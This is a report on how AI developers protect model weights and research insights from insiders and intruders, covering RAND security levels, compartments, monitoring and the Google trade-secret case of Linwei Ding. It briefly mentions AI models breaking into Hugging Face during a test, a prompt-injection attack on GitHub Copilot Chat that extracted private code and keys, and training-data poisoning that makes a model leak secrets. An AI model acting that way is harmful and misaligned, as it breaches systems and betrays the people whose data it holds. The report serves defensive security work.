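RAND expects developers to encrypt stored weights from SL1 onwards. With ordinary encryption, though, the chips have to decrypt the weights before calculating with them. Someone who controls the server at that moment may be able to copy the decrypted weights from its memory.

Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware (a trusted execution environment). The hardware creates the decryption key inside that area, never releases it, and runs only code that the developer has already checked and signed. This code can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. RAND includes the technique at SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the best next step for protecting weights.

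In mid-2024 RAND thought the technology might not be ready for everyday use on AI chips, and the versions then available didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip. The protection also makes research less flexible, because researchers can't run a new experiment on the protected weights until somebody has reviewed and signed the code. The hardware will run malicious code if an insider can get it signed, so signing needs two-person authorisation too.

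For SL5, RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that would store the weights and allow only fine-tuning and ordinary use. RAND knew of no working example. Groups of these devices would have to exchange data quickly enough to run a large model, and RAND did not resolve how they could do this without giving an attacker a way to extract the weights.

### What developers say they have deployed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress limits and two-person authorisation, which the company introduced or strengthened for the release of Claude Opus 4. Employees who need access to weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also requires extra review for some changes to security code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, which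 saves time but shouldn't count as a second person's approval.

Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary and experimental. It expected them eventually to be low enough to make stealing the weights without detection very difficult, which suggests that they weren't yet that low in May 2025. It said that building the limits had already helped by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. *Activating ASL3 protections*, a shorter Anthropic announcement, listed better defences against sophisticated insiders as future work. Those insiders include anyone who can request access to the weights, so two-person authorisation applies mainly to people the company hadn't yet promised to stop.

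Anthropic has since tested much stricter isolation. In May 2026, it wrote that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, mainly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity, but had given less attention to physical security. It planned to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future" and had started adding other controls from the project to its working systems.

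The company has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It is meant to detect tampering, but it could also make it harder to smuggle out pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary.

#### Independent checks

These accounts come from Anthropic itself. The company said in 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design and suggested important improvements, but it didn't say what they were. It also holds several security certificates, including one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Auditors for these certificates check that a company manages its security in an orderly way, but they don't normally test whether an engineer could get a 2-terabyte file past a particular limit.

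Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has had the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Such a review could provide a more independent check, but the power to request one does not guarantee that a review testing the controls on weights will be published.

Outsiders' estimates also don't establish whether any developer keeps to RAND's limits of 50 and 20 people. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives only a rough SL3 rating. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, the critique behind the dispute over cloud providers, is an argument about the company's promise, not an inspection of its systems.

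To test its controls convincingly, a developer could give outside experts an employee's credentials and ask them to extract a dummy file the same size as the weights. RAND already recommends giving outside testers employee credentials at SL3. At SL4, it also recommends software that constantly tries to send data out of the protected site, and a team that looks for routes the software has missed. The developer could publish the result and the date without revealing how the testers got in.

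### Administrators

Administrators run the servers, create accounts, manage encryption keys and maintain the approval system. An administrator who wanted to steal the weights might not have to request access. He could add himself to the list of approved people, raise the egress limit for one night, or restore a backup on a server he controls.

Cloud providers employ administrators too, and a developer has much less say in whom they hire. Anthropic says it requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders and approval for access to deployed models. RAND would go further at SL4, with a clear rule that third parties never have access to the weights or the protected site. It suspects that standard cloud services couldn't meet that level's requirements for storing weights.

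The first remedy is to protect the controls as strictly as the weights. RAND treats any code or setting that affects the weights' security as sensitive, so an administrator who wants to change the egress limit needs a second approval. It also warns against features that let someone force a change through. At SL3, the developer keeps a read-only reference copy of its security software and frequently compares it with the running version, which should reveal any unapproved change.

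A developer can then divide the administrators' powers. If one person manages the encrypted files and another manages the keys, neither can read the weights alone. Neither should be able to edit the logs of their own actions, so RAND wants SL4 systems to send logs through a one-way hardware link to a separate network. Confidential computing would limit administrators further, since a server's administrator could shut it down but couldn't read the weights inside the protected area.

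RAND also requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. Two-person authorisation and an egress limit aren't independent layers if the same administrator can switch off both.

These rules are hardest to follow in an emergency. When a service that earns millions of dollars a day goes down at night, the fastest solution is to let one experienced administrator bypass all the controls. It is safer to use an emergency account that two people must unlock together, with an immediate alert to the security team and a review the next day. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and any company that has added controls to existing systems probably has similar gaps.

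RAND's much stricter rule for SL5 forbids any way of recovering a lost key, because an insider could use the recovery system to gain access. A company that loses the only key to a model also loses the model, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

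## Limiting who can read code, research notes and plans

A developer could protect every copy of its model weights and still lose its training method, because a thief may only need to remember it. In their RAND study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads. A thief could copy the code, take a document or get one of the developers to talk.

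Insights are harder to protect when they are short, when many employees need them, or when outsiders can work them out from the finished product. The researchers saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. An idea worth hundreds of millions of dollars may fit in a sentence, and half the engineering team may need it for their work. The developer therefore has to decide who may know what, which is much more complicated than guarding a few servers.

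### RAND's report on algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop in May 2025 and on follow-up interviews. They divide insights by the stage of development at which a company uses them:

- Training insights change what a developer trains or how it trains it. Examples are a new architecture, a better way to filter data, or a rule for splitting a computing budget between a larger model and more data.
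- Post-training insights improve a model after the expensive first stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer.
- Deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it, for example by storing its weights less precisely or connecting it to a search engine.

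Generally, only states and large rivals have the resources to use a stolen insight. Post-training and deployment insights are an exception because they often take few resources to apply, so a small group could use stolen ones to make a freely available model more capable.

The researchers list 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights. Five of the six new ones don't require breaking into a computer. A thief can draw an employee out in conversation, learn from a former employee, watch or listen from outside the building, hide a recording device inside it, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is to poison a model's training data so that a particular phrase or date later makes it leak secrets.

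Information on a screen is easy for others to read. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of their attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Conversation is probably harder to control. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. People who leave also take what they know with them, and the company can't cancel it as it would a password.

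RAND's security levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. A developer doesn't need the same level for both. It might aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to try to steal the weights.

To show how the levels differ, the researchers imagine Dr Chen, who chooses training data at an AI developer. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

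| Level | Some of the measures it adds | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Strong login controls on test models; intrusion detection | She reads the full recipe in the other team's repository, as any employee could |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need the information; access by role | She asks her manager, and the other team's lead sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names and member lists; no personal devices for research | A member writes a summary without the techniques, and the company logs the transfer |
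| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; soundproof rooms; travel rules | Two members approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark |
| ISL5 | Isolated buildings; no remote work; one compartment per person at the top level | Two people hand over the summary on a storage device, and she never learns who wrote it |

Compartments limit both the chance that any one insight leaks and how much a single leak reveals. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and ten valuable insights, and each researcher has an independent 0.1% chance each year of passing on everything they can read. If everyone can read everything, there is a 63% chance each year that all ten insights leak. With ten compartments of 100 people, each insight has about a 10% chance of leaking. That rises to about 18% if every researcher belongs to two compartments, so a developer can lose much of the benefit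 by giving people access to more compartments.

### Setting up a compartment

A compartment is a body of information open only to named people who need it for their work. Restricting one folder doesn't create a compartment if other people can still read the same information in old chats, calendars or copies.

The developer first decides what to put in a compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest considering how easily a rival could apply an insight to its own models and how long the insight would stay valuable, which may be weeks or years. If rivals will probably discover it within a month, a compartment isn't worth the trouble. Failed experiments often belong in one, because knowing what doesn't work saves a rival time and money. The same procedure works for plans, such as a launch date or a negotiation with a ministry. Someone should write down what the compartment covers and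 what its members may tell colleagues, then choose a code name that reveals nothing about the contents.

Each compartment needs an owner, preferably a senior person who understands the material well enough to judge whether a colleague needs it. The owner approves members and decides what material may leave the compartment. Some owners will be tempted to keep out internal competitors, so colleagues should be able to appeal a refusal to someone outside the team.

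The owner lists members by name, with a reason and an end date for each. Owners can easily forget people who don't do the research but can see it, such as system administrators, the assistant who books meetings and the finance staff who approve the computing budget. The company's login system should take its permissions directly from the list, so that removing a name ends that person's access to every repository and channel at once. At ISL3, members also sign a confidentiality agreement specific to the compartment.

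The team then moves the material into its own repository and private chat channels, and deletes the originals, including old drafts, notebooks and files on laptops. Engineers outside the team may still need to run the code, so RAND recommends a system that assembles the sensitive parts only when a job runs, then removes them or restricts access to them.

Companies tend to overlook meetings. A calendar entry titled "Halving training costs with synthetic data" reveals the idea to everyone who can open the calendar, and a recruiter can learn from the guest list whom to approach. Entries should show only the code name, with guests and attachments hidden. The team should meet in a room that nobody can see into, turn off automatic transcription, and have the room and its conferencing equipment checked for hidden devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2004 case in which Australian agents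 posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil.

Colleagues outside the compartment will have legitimate questions, and a member can answer them with a summary that leaves out the method, as in Dr Chen's case. The security team should review these requests across all compartments. One summary may reveal little, but someone who asks every compartment for one could be assembling the whole picture.

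Every few months, and whenever someone changes jobs, the owner should review the member list and compare it with the access people actually have. Once the company publishes the insight, abandons it or finds that rivals have it too, the owner closes the compartment and then opens, archives or deletes the material. The owner should keep the list of former members in case of a later leak. If nobody closes compartments, they accumulate until staff start working around them.

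### OpenAI's shared repository

OpenAI took a much more open approach. It kept most of its code in one shared repository, or monorepo, according to five people cited in a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anyone with access to the code could therefore see sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. Some employees complained about these practices for years.

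A shared repository lets engineers reuse other teams' work and fix a fault once instead of in many places. But it also lets an intruder who takes over one engineer's account read most of what the company's engineers can read. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo.

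OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. This is compatible with what the five people said, since most of the code could be in the monorepo and most of the secrets elsewhere. But outsiders can't check how well OpenAI has separated the two, and sorting code by sensitivity is difficult because a default setting in ordinary training code, or a comment explaining why somebody changed it, can reveal an insight.

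Chat is even harder to sort by who should read it. An intruder got into OpenAI's systems in 2023 and stole information about GPT-4, according to NDTV. The company said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, which means employees had been discussing details of GPT-4 where every colleague could read them.

OpenAI has since restricted some information. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had adopted "information tenting", which limits who may know about a project. Staff developing the o1 model, then code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the "tent" before discussing it in shared office space. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work, but neither said when or by how much.

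The security work OpenAI announced in 2026 was meant mainly to contain its own AI models rather than to guard against insiders. Some of the models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes fewer standing privileges, better security logs and stronger isolation in the company's research systems. That month an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, also moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

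OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a company-wide search for software flaws that involved more than 250 people and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. On 2 November OpenAI announced another such sprint, this time with Cathedral, a security start-up that had recently claimed to have hacked into Anthropic's Slack channels. Fixing flaws makes it harder for someone to get around their permissions, but it does nothing about an employee whose permissions are already too broad. Of these measures, only the cut in standing privileges clearly addresses that problem.

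### Internal AI assistants

An internal AI assistant answers employees' questions by searching the company's documents, code and messages. It typically keeps an index of this material, retrieves the passages that seem relevant and passes them to a model, which writes the answer. This would help someone looking for information to steal as much as it helps a new engineer who doesn't know where anything is.

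Many companies have relied on obscurity to protect internal information without quite realising it. If 3,000 people may open a folder but only ten know that it exists, about ten people will read it, but an AI assistant can find it for the others. The density and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may have deterred some would-be thieves, NDTV reported, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. AI tools can expose plans in the same way. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over a hidden recorder at OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia.

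#### Setting permissions

Most importantly, the assistant should search with the permissions of the person asking. If it searches through one account that can read almost everything, it can give a restricted document to someone who has no right to open it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant effectively bypasses access controls. Permissions should be checked at the time of the question, because an index built last week may still include files that the person can no longer open. The check also has to happen before the model receives any text, because withholding a document protects it much better than instructing the model to keep it secret.

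Training an assistant on internal code creates a separate risk, because the assistant may reproduce a restricted technique in its suggestions, where there are no file permissions to check. From ISL2 upwards, RAND calls for assessing the risk before training a model on sensitive insights, and for keeping any such model within the same security boundary as the insights.

Before launching an assistant, the developer should list everything open to the whole company and ask its owners what they would mind a stranger finding. Compartments should stay out of the general index. If members want an assistant, they can have a separate one whose index and saved conversations stay inside the compartment. Testers can then log in as employees from different teams and try to get the general assistant to reveal planted fake secrets.

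An AI assistant that can send messages or load web pages needs tighter limits, because an outsider can hide instructions in something it will read. In 2025, researchers used this kind of attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, to extract source code and access keys from private repositories. At ISL4, RAND would bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that send data to an outside company.

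#### Logging queries

For each query, the developer should log who asked, the exact question, the documents the assistant retrieved or refused to retrieve, and the answer, because a normal file log may show only that the assistant's account opened a document. The people who administer the assistant shouldn't be able to edit these records. The developer should also limit who can read the records and should delete them after a fixed period, since researchers' questions show what they are working on and some will be personal.

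Even when permissions are correct, an assistant can combine harmless facts into a sensitive one. A staff directory, a travel booking and a shared calendar might together show which executive will meet which minister, and where. The developer can leave calendars and travel bookings out of the index for people who don't need them, but it can't foresee every harmful combination. For plans in particular, the query log may be the only place to notice what an employee is piecing together.

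### What secrecy costs research

AI grew out of academia, where scientists discuss their work openly. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture because it attracts staff and helps people have new ideas, according to NDTV.

Compartments slow research when, for example, staff have to wait for an owner's approval or repeat an experiment that another team has already tried. They can also hide mistakes. Suppose the secret recipe in Dr Chen's company only seems to work well because test questions slipped into the training data. Dr Chen would be the most likely person to notice, because she knows the data better than anyone on the other team. But from ISL2 upwards she sees only a summary, written by people who believe the recipe works.

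Supporters of stricter limits think openness is a habit from a time when the secrets mattered less. Some OpenAI employees have become more worried about openness as AI grows more capable. The experts RAND consulted strongly agreed that insights need to be compartmentalized, but disagreed sharply about measures that would hurt productivity and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be burdensome, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden for a particular company.

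RAND's evidence on how much access limits would hinder work consists of these opinions, and the people who would be hindered most had little say. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, while most of the others worked in some branch of security. OpenAI, which has more direct experience, wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, it gave no figure for the delay, and the delay came from isolating AI models, not from restricting what staff could read. A developer could measure how much its own compartments slow work by recording how long access requests take, how many of them owners refuse, and how often two teams unknowingly run the same experiment.

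A rough calculation may help weigh the delay that compartments cause against the harm from theft. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. If that pace continues, a developer whose compartments kept its research permanently one month behind would need about 9% more computing power. A rival that was six months behind and stole everything would need about 40% less than before. But the delay would be certain, while the theft might never happen, and rivals discover many things on their own. This favours compartments for the few insights that give a developer most of its lead, and keeping ordinary research open to staff.

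Safety staff need exceptions to limits on access. To judge whether a model is deceptive, they may need its training data, the rules for rewarding it and the results of earlier tests, which different teams hold. If each team gives them only a summary, a team that has made a mistake also decides what the safety staff learn about it. Secrecy about plans can be just as harmful, because people who don't know the release date can't warn that they need more time to finish testing.

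A developer can appoint safety reviewers when it opens a compartment, let them read the original material, and allow them to raise concerns outside the compartment. But a reviewer with access to every compartment is an excellent target for a spy. Giving each reviewer access to only a few compartments limits that risk but makes it more likely that nobody will notice a problem involving several of them. It is hard to see how thorough safety review could work under ISL5, where people in the most sensitive compartments are not allowed to work in any other.

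OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors offer a partial template. On 16 November 2026 it signed up four organisations to examine the safety of its models and agreed to give them access to some of its source code, training data and internal discussions. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

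The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. That seems right, but the agreements do separate permission to read from permission to publish, which safety review needs. If a company can arrange this for outsiders on a four-month project, it has little excuse for keeping its own safety staff out of a compartment.

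## Monitoring staff and investigating what it finds

Some people need a developer's weights or training methods for their work, and access limits can't stop those people from misusing them. Monitoring gives the developer a chance to notice the misuse. Most alerts concern innocent people, so how investigators follow up matters a lot.

### What employers watch

Most of the records come from systems that a company runs anyway. File servers log who opened which document. Software on company laptops logs the programs people install and the files they copy. Door readers record badges, cameras record faces, and login systems record IP addresses. Many companies add a data loss prevention system, which inspects outgoing files and blocks or logs those that seem confidential.

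Google was monitoring its staff when its engineer Linwei Ding was stealing from it, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The company collected badge times, IP addresses and login records in one database, which software and human analysts checked regularly. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system would generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Google also told staff to report remote work from abroad, and automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China.

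None of these records would reveal a hidden recorder like the one at issue in the OpenAI case, so a developer also has to search the rooms where people discuss its secrets. Searchers look behind panels and inside sockets and chargers, and scan for radio signals. A radio scan will miss a device that stores sound without transmitting it, but a nonlinear junction detector, which responds to electronic components, can find one even when it has no power. Anyone with a badge can plant a device after a search, so searches work best at irregular times and shortly before the most sensitive meetings.

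### How a record becomes an alert

The simplest monitoring method is a fixed rule, such as flagging every upload of more than 50 files to a personal account or every attempt to open a restricted folder. Investigators can easily explain why the alert was raised, but a thief who guesses the upload limit can stay below it.

Software can also compare a person's activity with their own past activity. If an engineer normally opens 40 documents a day, the software flags the day she opens 900. This method would probably have flagged the sudden jump in the number of accounts that Ali Alzabarah allegedly viewed at Twitter. It works badly for new staff, who have no past activity to compare, and for anyone who slowly increases their copying, because the software comes to treat the theft as normal.

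Comparing people with colleagues who do the same job avoids that problem. If one member of a team keeps opening chip designs that nobody else on the team uses, she will stand out however long she has been doing it. But a specialist with no real peers will always look odd, as will the person who writes the team's documentation.

All three methods have to handle a huge amount of data. Google security staff said at Ding's trial that one logging system recorded about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity each day, The Wire China reported. Software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded another six million events a day. If a rule wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those events, it would produce 600 false alerts a day. AI tools like those Anthropic plans to use on its development logs can read far more than human analysts can, but because insiders are rare, false alerts can still far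 outnumber real ones.

### Why most alerts are wrong

#### Illustration: 5,000 staff and five threats

Suppose that five of a company's 5,000 staff are threats, and that its detector catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag four of the five threats and about 50 of the 4,995 other staff, so only about 7% of the people flagged would be threats.

A second signal can greatly increase the share of flagged people who are threats if it is independent, meaning that innocent people who trigger the first signal are no more likely than other innocent people to trigger the second. If the second signal is as accurate as the first, an average of 3.2 threats and about 0.5 innocent people will trigger both, so about 86% of the people with both signals will be threats.

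Before any signal, the odds that an employee is a threat are 5 to 4,995, or roughly 1 to 1,000. Each signal multiplies the odds by 80, because it flags 80% of threats and 1% of innocent people. After one signal, the odds are about 80 to 1,000, and after two they are about 6,400 to 1,000.

| Evidence required before investigating | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
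|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector alone | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Also a weak independent signal (catches 50%, wrongly flags 10%) | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| Also a strong independent signal (catches 80%, wrongly flags 1%) | 3.2 | 0.5 | 86% |
| Also a strong signal that half of the wrongly flagged people trigger too | 3.2 | 25 | 11% |

Related signals are easy to mistake for independent ones. A product deadline can cause both large downloads and late nights, so the two together are weaker evidence of theft than they may seem. An upload to a personal account and a badge scan that conflicts with the login address are closer to independent.

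Requiring two signals also means missing more threats, an average of 1.8 of the five instead of one. To catch more of them, the company can check records it already holds after a single alert, and suspend someone only when independent evidence supports the alert. False alerts also accumulate over time, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of staff every week will produce about 2,600 a year.

### Linwei Ding at Google

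Ding's case is the best-documented failure of monitoring at an AI developer. A jury convicted him of theft, though it didn't have to decide every detail prosecutors alleged.

#### How he copied the files

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train its AI models. From August 2020 he discussed jobs in China with a recruiter on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Google could not see those messages.

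On 21 May 2022 Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal Google Drive folder. He had pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes application on his work laptop, then converted the notes into PDFs. He continued until 2 May 2023 and uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files in total. Google's logs recorded the uploads from the first day, but a member of its security team testified that pasting had removed details the detection software relied on, such as the author's identifier and the folder a document came from.

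Comparing Ding's note-taking with his past habits would probably not have helped, because he had taken copious notes since he joined. A rule that flagged bulk uploads might have helped, because few engineers have a good reason to send 129 PDFs from a work laptop to a personal account in one day, whatever the files contain.

Counts of what he took vary. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) referred to more than 500 files, and the indictment that replaced it a year later referred to more than 1,000. By the trial, prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded over 14,000 pages, including 105 trade secrets.

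#### Two undisclosed roles

Ding started uploading about three weeks before he began receiving emails about a job offer, although some press accounts put the offer before the first theft. The emails began on 13 June 2022 and concerned an offer to become chief technology officer of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a Chinese start-up. He had already spoken to its chairman by video in May. He never told Google about the role, and the evidence was in his private messages and the start-up's files.

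Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. Google could have learned from its login records that he was there, but only the investors and people at Rongshu knew about the meetings.

By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded a company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups. The application left traces on his work laptop. According to prosecutors, he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and set up a fake email account in the man's name. The day before MiraclePlus was due to phone the reference, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. On 19 August he uploaded a product video from the laptop to his personal account, and a MiraclePlus executive watched it three days later. Google had logs of all this, but apparently nobody there examined them until after he resigned.

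On 24 November Ding presented Zhisuan in Beijing and boasted about his work at Google. The next day MiraclePlus published a summary that named him and his employer. Anyone could find the summary, but Google didn't learn of the presentation for about five weeks.

#### The upload Google noticed

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Google noticed this upload, which came more than 18 months after his first. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the security team worried that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

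Bradley Fuller, a Google investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be in the office. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work, had no other job and didn't intend to leave. He signed an affidavit stating he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. Fuller closed the case.

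Google already held evidence that Ding was hiding something. He had given his badge to an intern, who scanned it at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while his laptop's IP address placed him in China. The Impossible Location Signal was meant to catch this mismatch, but Google failed to flag it. The intern testified that colleagues fairly often scanned each other's badges after Google introduced an office attendance policy in 2023. If so, the policy made the badge records less useful for security.

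Fuller learned almost nothing from Ding's answers and affidavit, because a thief would say and sign the same things as an innocent employee. He could have learned much more by searching Ding's earlier uploads, checking his login address or looking for his name on Chinese websites. Google searched Ding's earlier activity three weeks later and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

Closing the case gave Ding time to make another copy. He had sworn that he no longer had any of Google's information. But less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. By then the files were in a personal account, which the FBI later searched with a warrant.

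#### The last days of his access

On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, without Google's knowledge. On 26 December he told his manager that he was resigning and would leave on 5 January. This gave his manager a strong warning sign, since security had asked Ding only 18 days earlier whether he was leaving. He kept his access, and on 28 December he tried to open a large number of internal documents, including some he had no permission to see. Google's logs recorded the attempts.

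That night someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. About an hour later, the security team suspended his access to the intranet but did not lock his laptop. At 7:30 the next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and repeatedly tried to log in. Half an hour later he deleted thousands of PDFs and the voice-changing program from the laptop. Google locked the laptop half an hour after that. Deleting the files didn't protect him because the logs survived, but locking the account and the laptop at the same time would have been safer.

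Investigators then found camera footage of the intern scanning his badge. Google collected his laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched the house on 6 January, one day before his flight.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's work on the insider threat was "horrific". Google's records on 8 December did contain enough to justify keeping the case open, although Eftimiades was speaking with hindsight and the 66 files Fuller was dealing with could have had an innocent explanation.

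#### Verdict, acquittal and sentence

On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the trade secrets to anyone.

In June, after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that on 29 June he denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial, but left open whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit China.

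On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and wrote that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The uploads behind the charges had ended that spring. Accounts that still say Ding was convicted of stealing for China's benefit are out of date. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, which makes it more worrying that Google missed it for so long.

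Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Mint reports that he was fined $25,000, while Miller reports $2,500. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and prosecutors for 70 months in prison, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

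The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment alleges that Ding signed over a 7% stake to a MiraclePlus affiliate in exchange for capital.

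### Departures

Employees who are about to leave have more reason than usual to take something, and they know their access will soon end. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme studied insiders who had stolen intellectual property and found that most took at least some of it within a month of resigning. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of files from an internal server and, according to prosecutors, "took a trade secret on his way out the door". He received an 18-month prison sentence in 2020 and a presidential pardon the following year.

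Concentrating on people who are leaving also makes alerts more accurate. Suppose 750 of the 5,000 staff in the earlier illustration leave in a year, and three of the five threats are among them. If the company applies the same detector only to those 750, it will flag on average 2.4 threats and between seven and eight innocent people. About 24% of alerts will be correct, compared with 7% across the whole company, but the company will miss the two threats who stay.

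xAI's suit against Xuechen Li involves an alleged theft of this kind. In August 2025 the company accused Li, an engineer, of copying confidential files about its Grok models before he left. It alleged that he had already accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Judges can make such orders before deciding whether an accusation is true. The present status of the suit is unclear, so the alleged theft shouldn't count as proved.

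When someone resigns, their manager should tell the security team the same day, and the team should reduce the person's access to what the handover requires. The team then reviews their past uploads, collects their devices, closes their accounts and revokes any API keys they created. For the most sensitive roles, it may be better to end access at once and pay the person for the notice period. This makes the handover harder. It can also feel like an accusation, so the company should do it for everyone who resigns from those roles.

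Reviewing a departing employee's last 30 days of activity isn't enough. Ding finished his main uploads almost eight months before he resigned, so a 30-day review would have found the 66 files he uploaded in December but missed more than 1,000 others. A thief who knows that the company cuts access on resignation will copy everything before giving notice.

### Objections to monitoring staff

#### Privacy law

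US law gives employers broad freedom to monitor their own systems. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts the interception of messages, with exceptions for consent and some business purposes. California law is stricter. It requires larger companies to tell employees what personal information they collect and why, and it generally prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A developer there therefore can't secretly install microphones in a meeting room to catch a thief, though it can search the room for hidden ones.

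European rules are stricter, which matters to developers with offices in London or Zurich. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. The court asked whether the employer had warned him, how much it had read, what reasons it had and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

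None of this prevents a developer from logging access to its weights or uploads from its laptops, but it does make collecting everything in case it proves useful risky. A developer would be safer monitoring only work systems, telling staff what it records, and deleting most records after a fixed period. That period has to be long enough to allow a search like the one that exposed Ding, perhaps two years for uploads.

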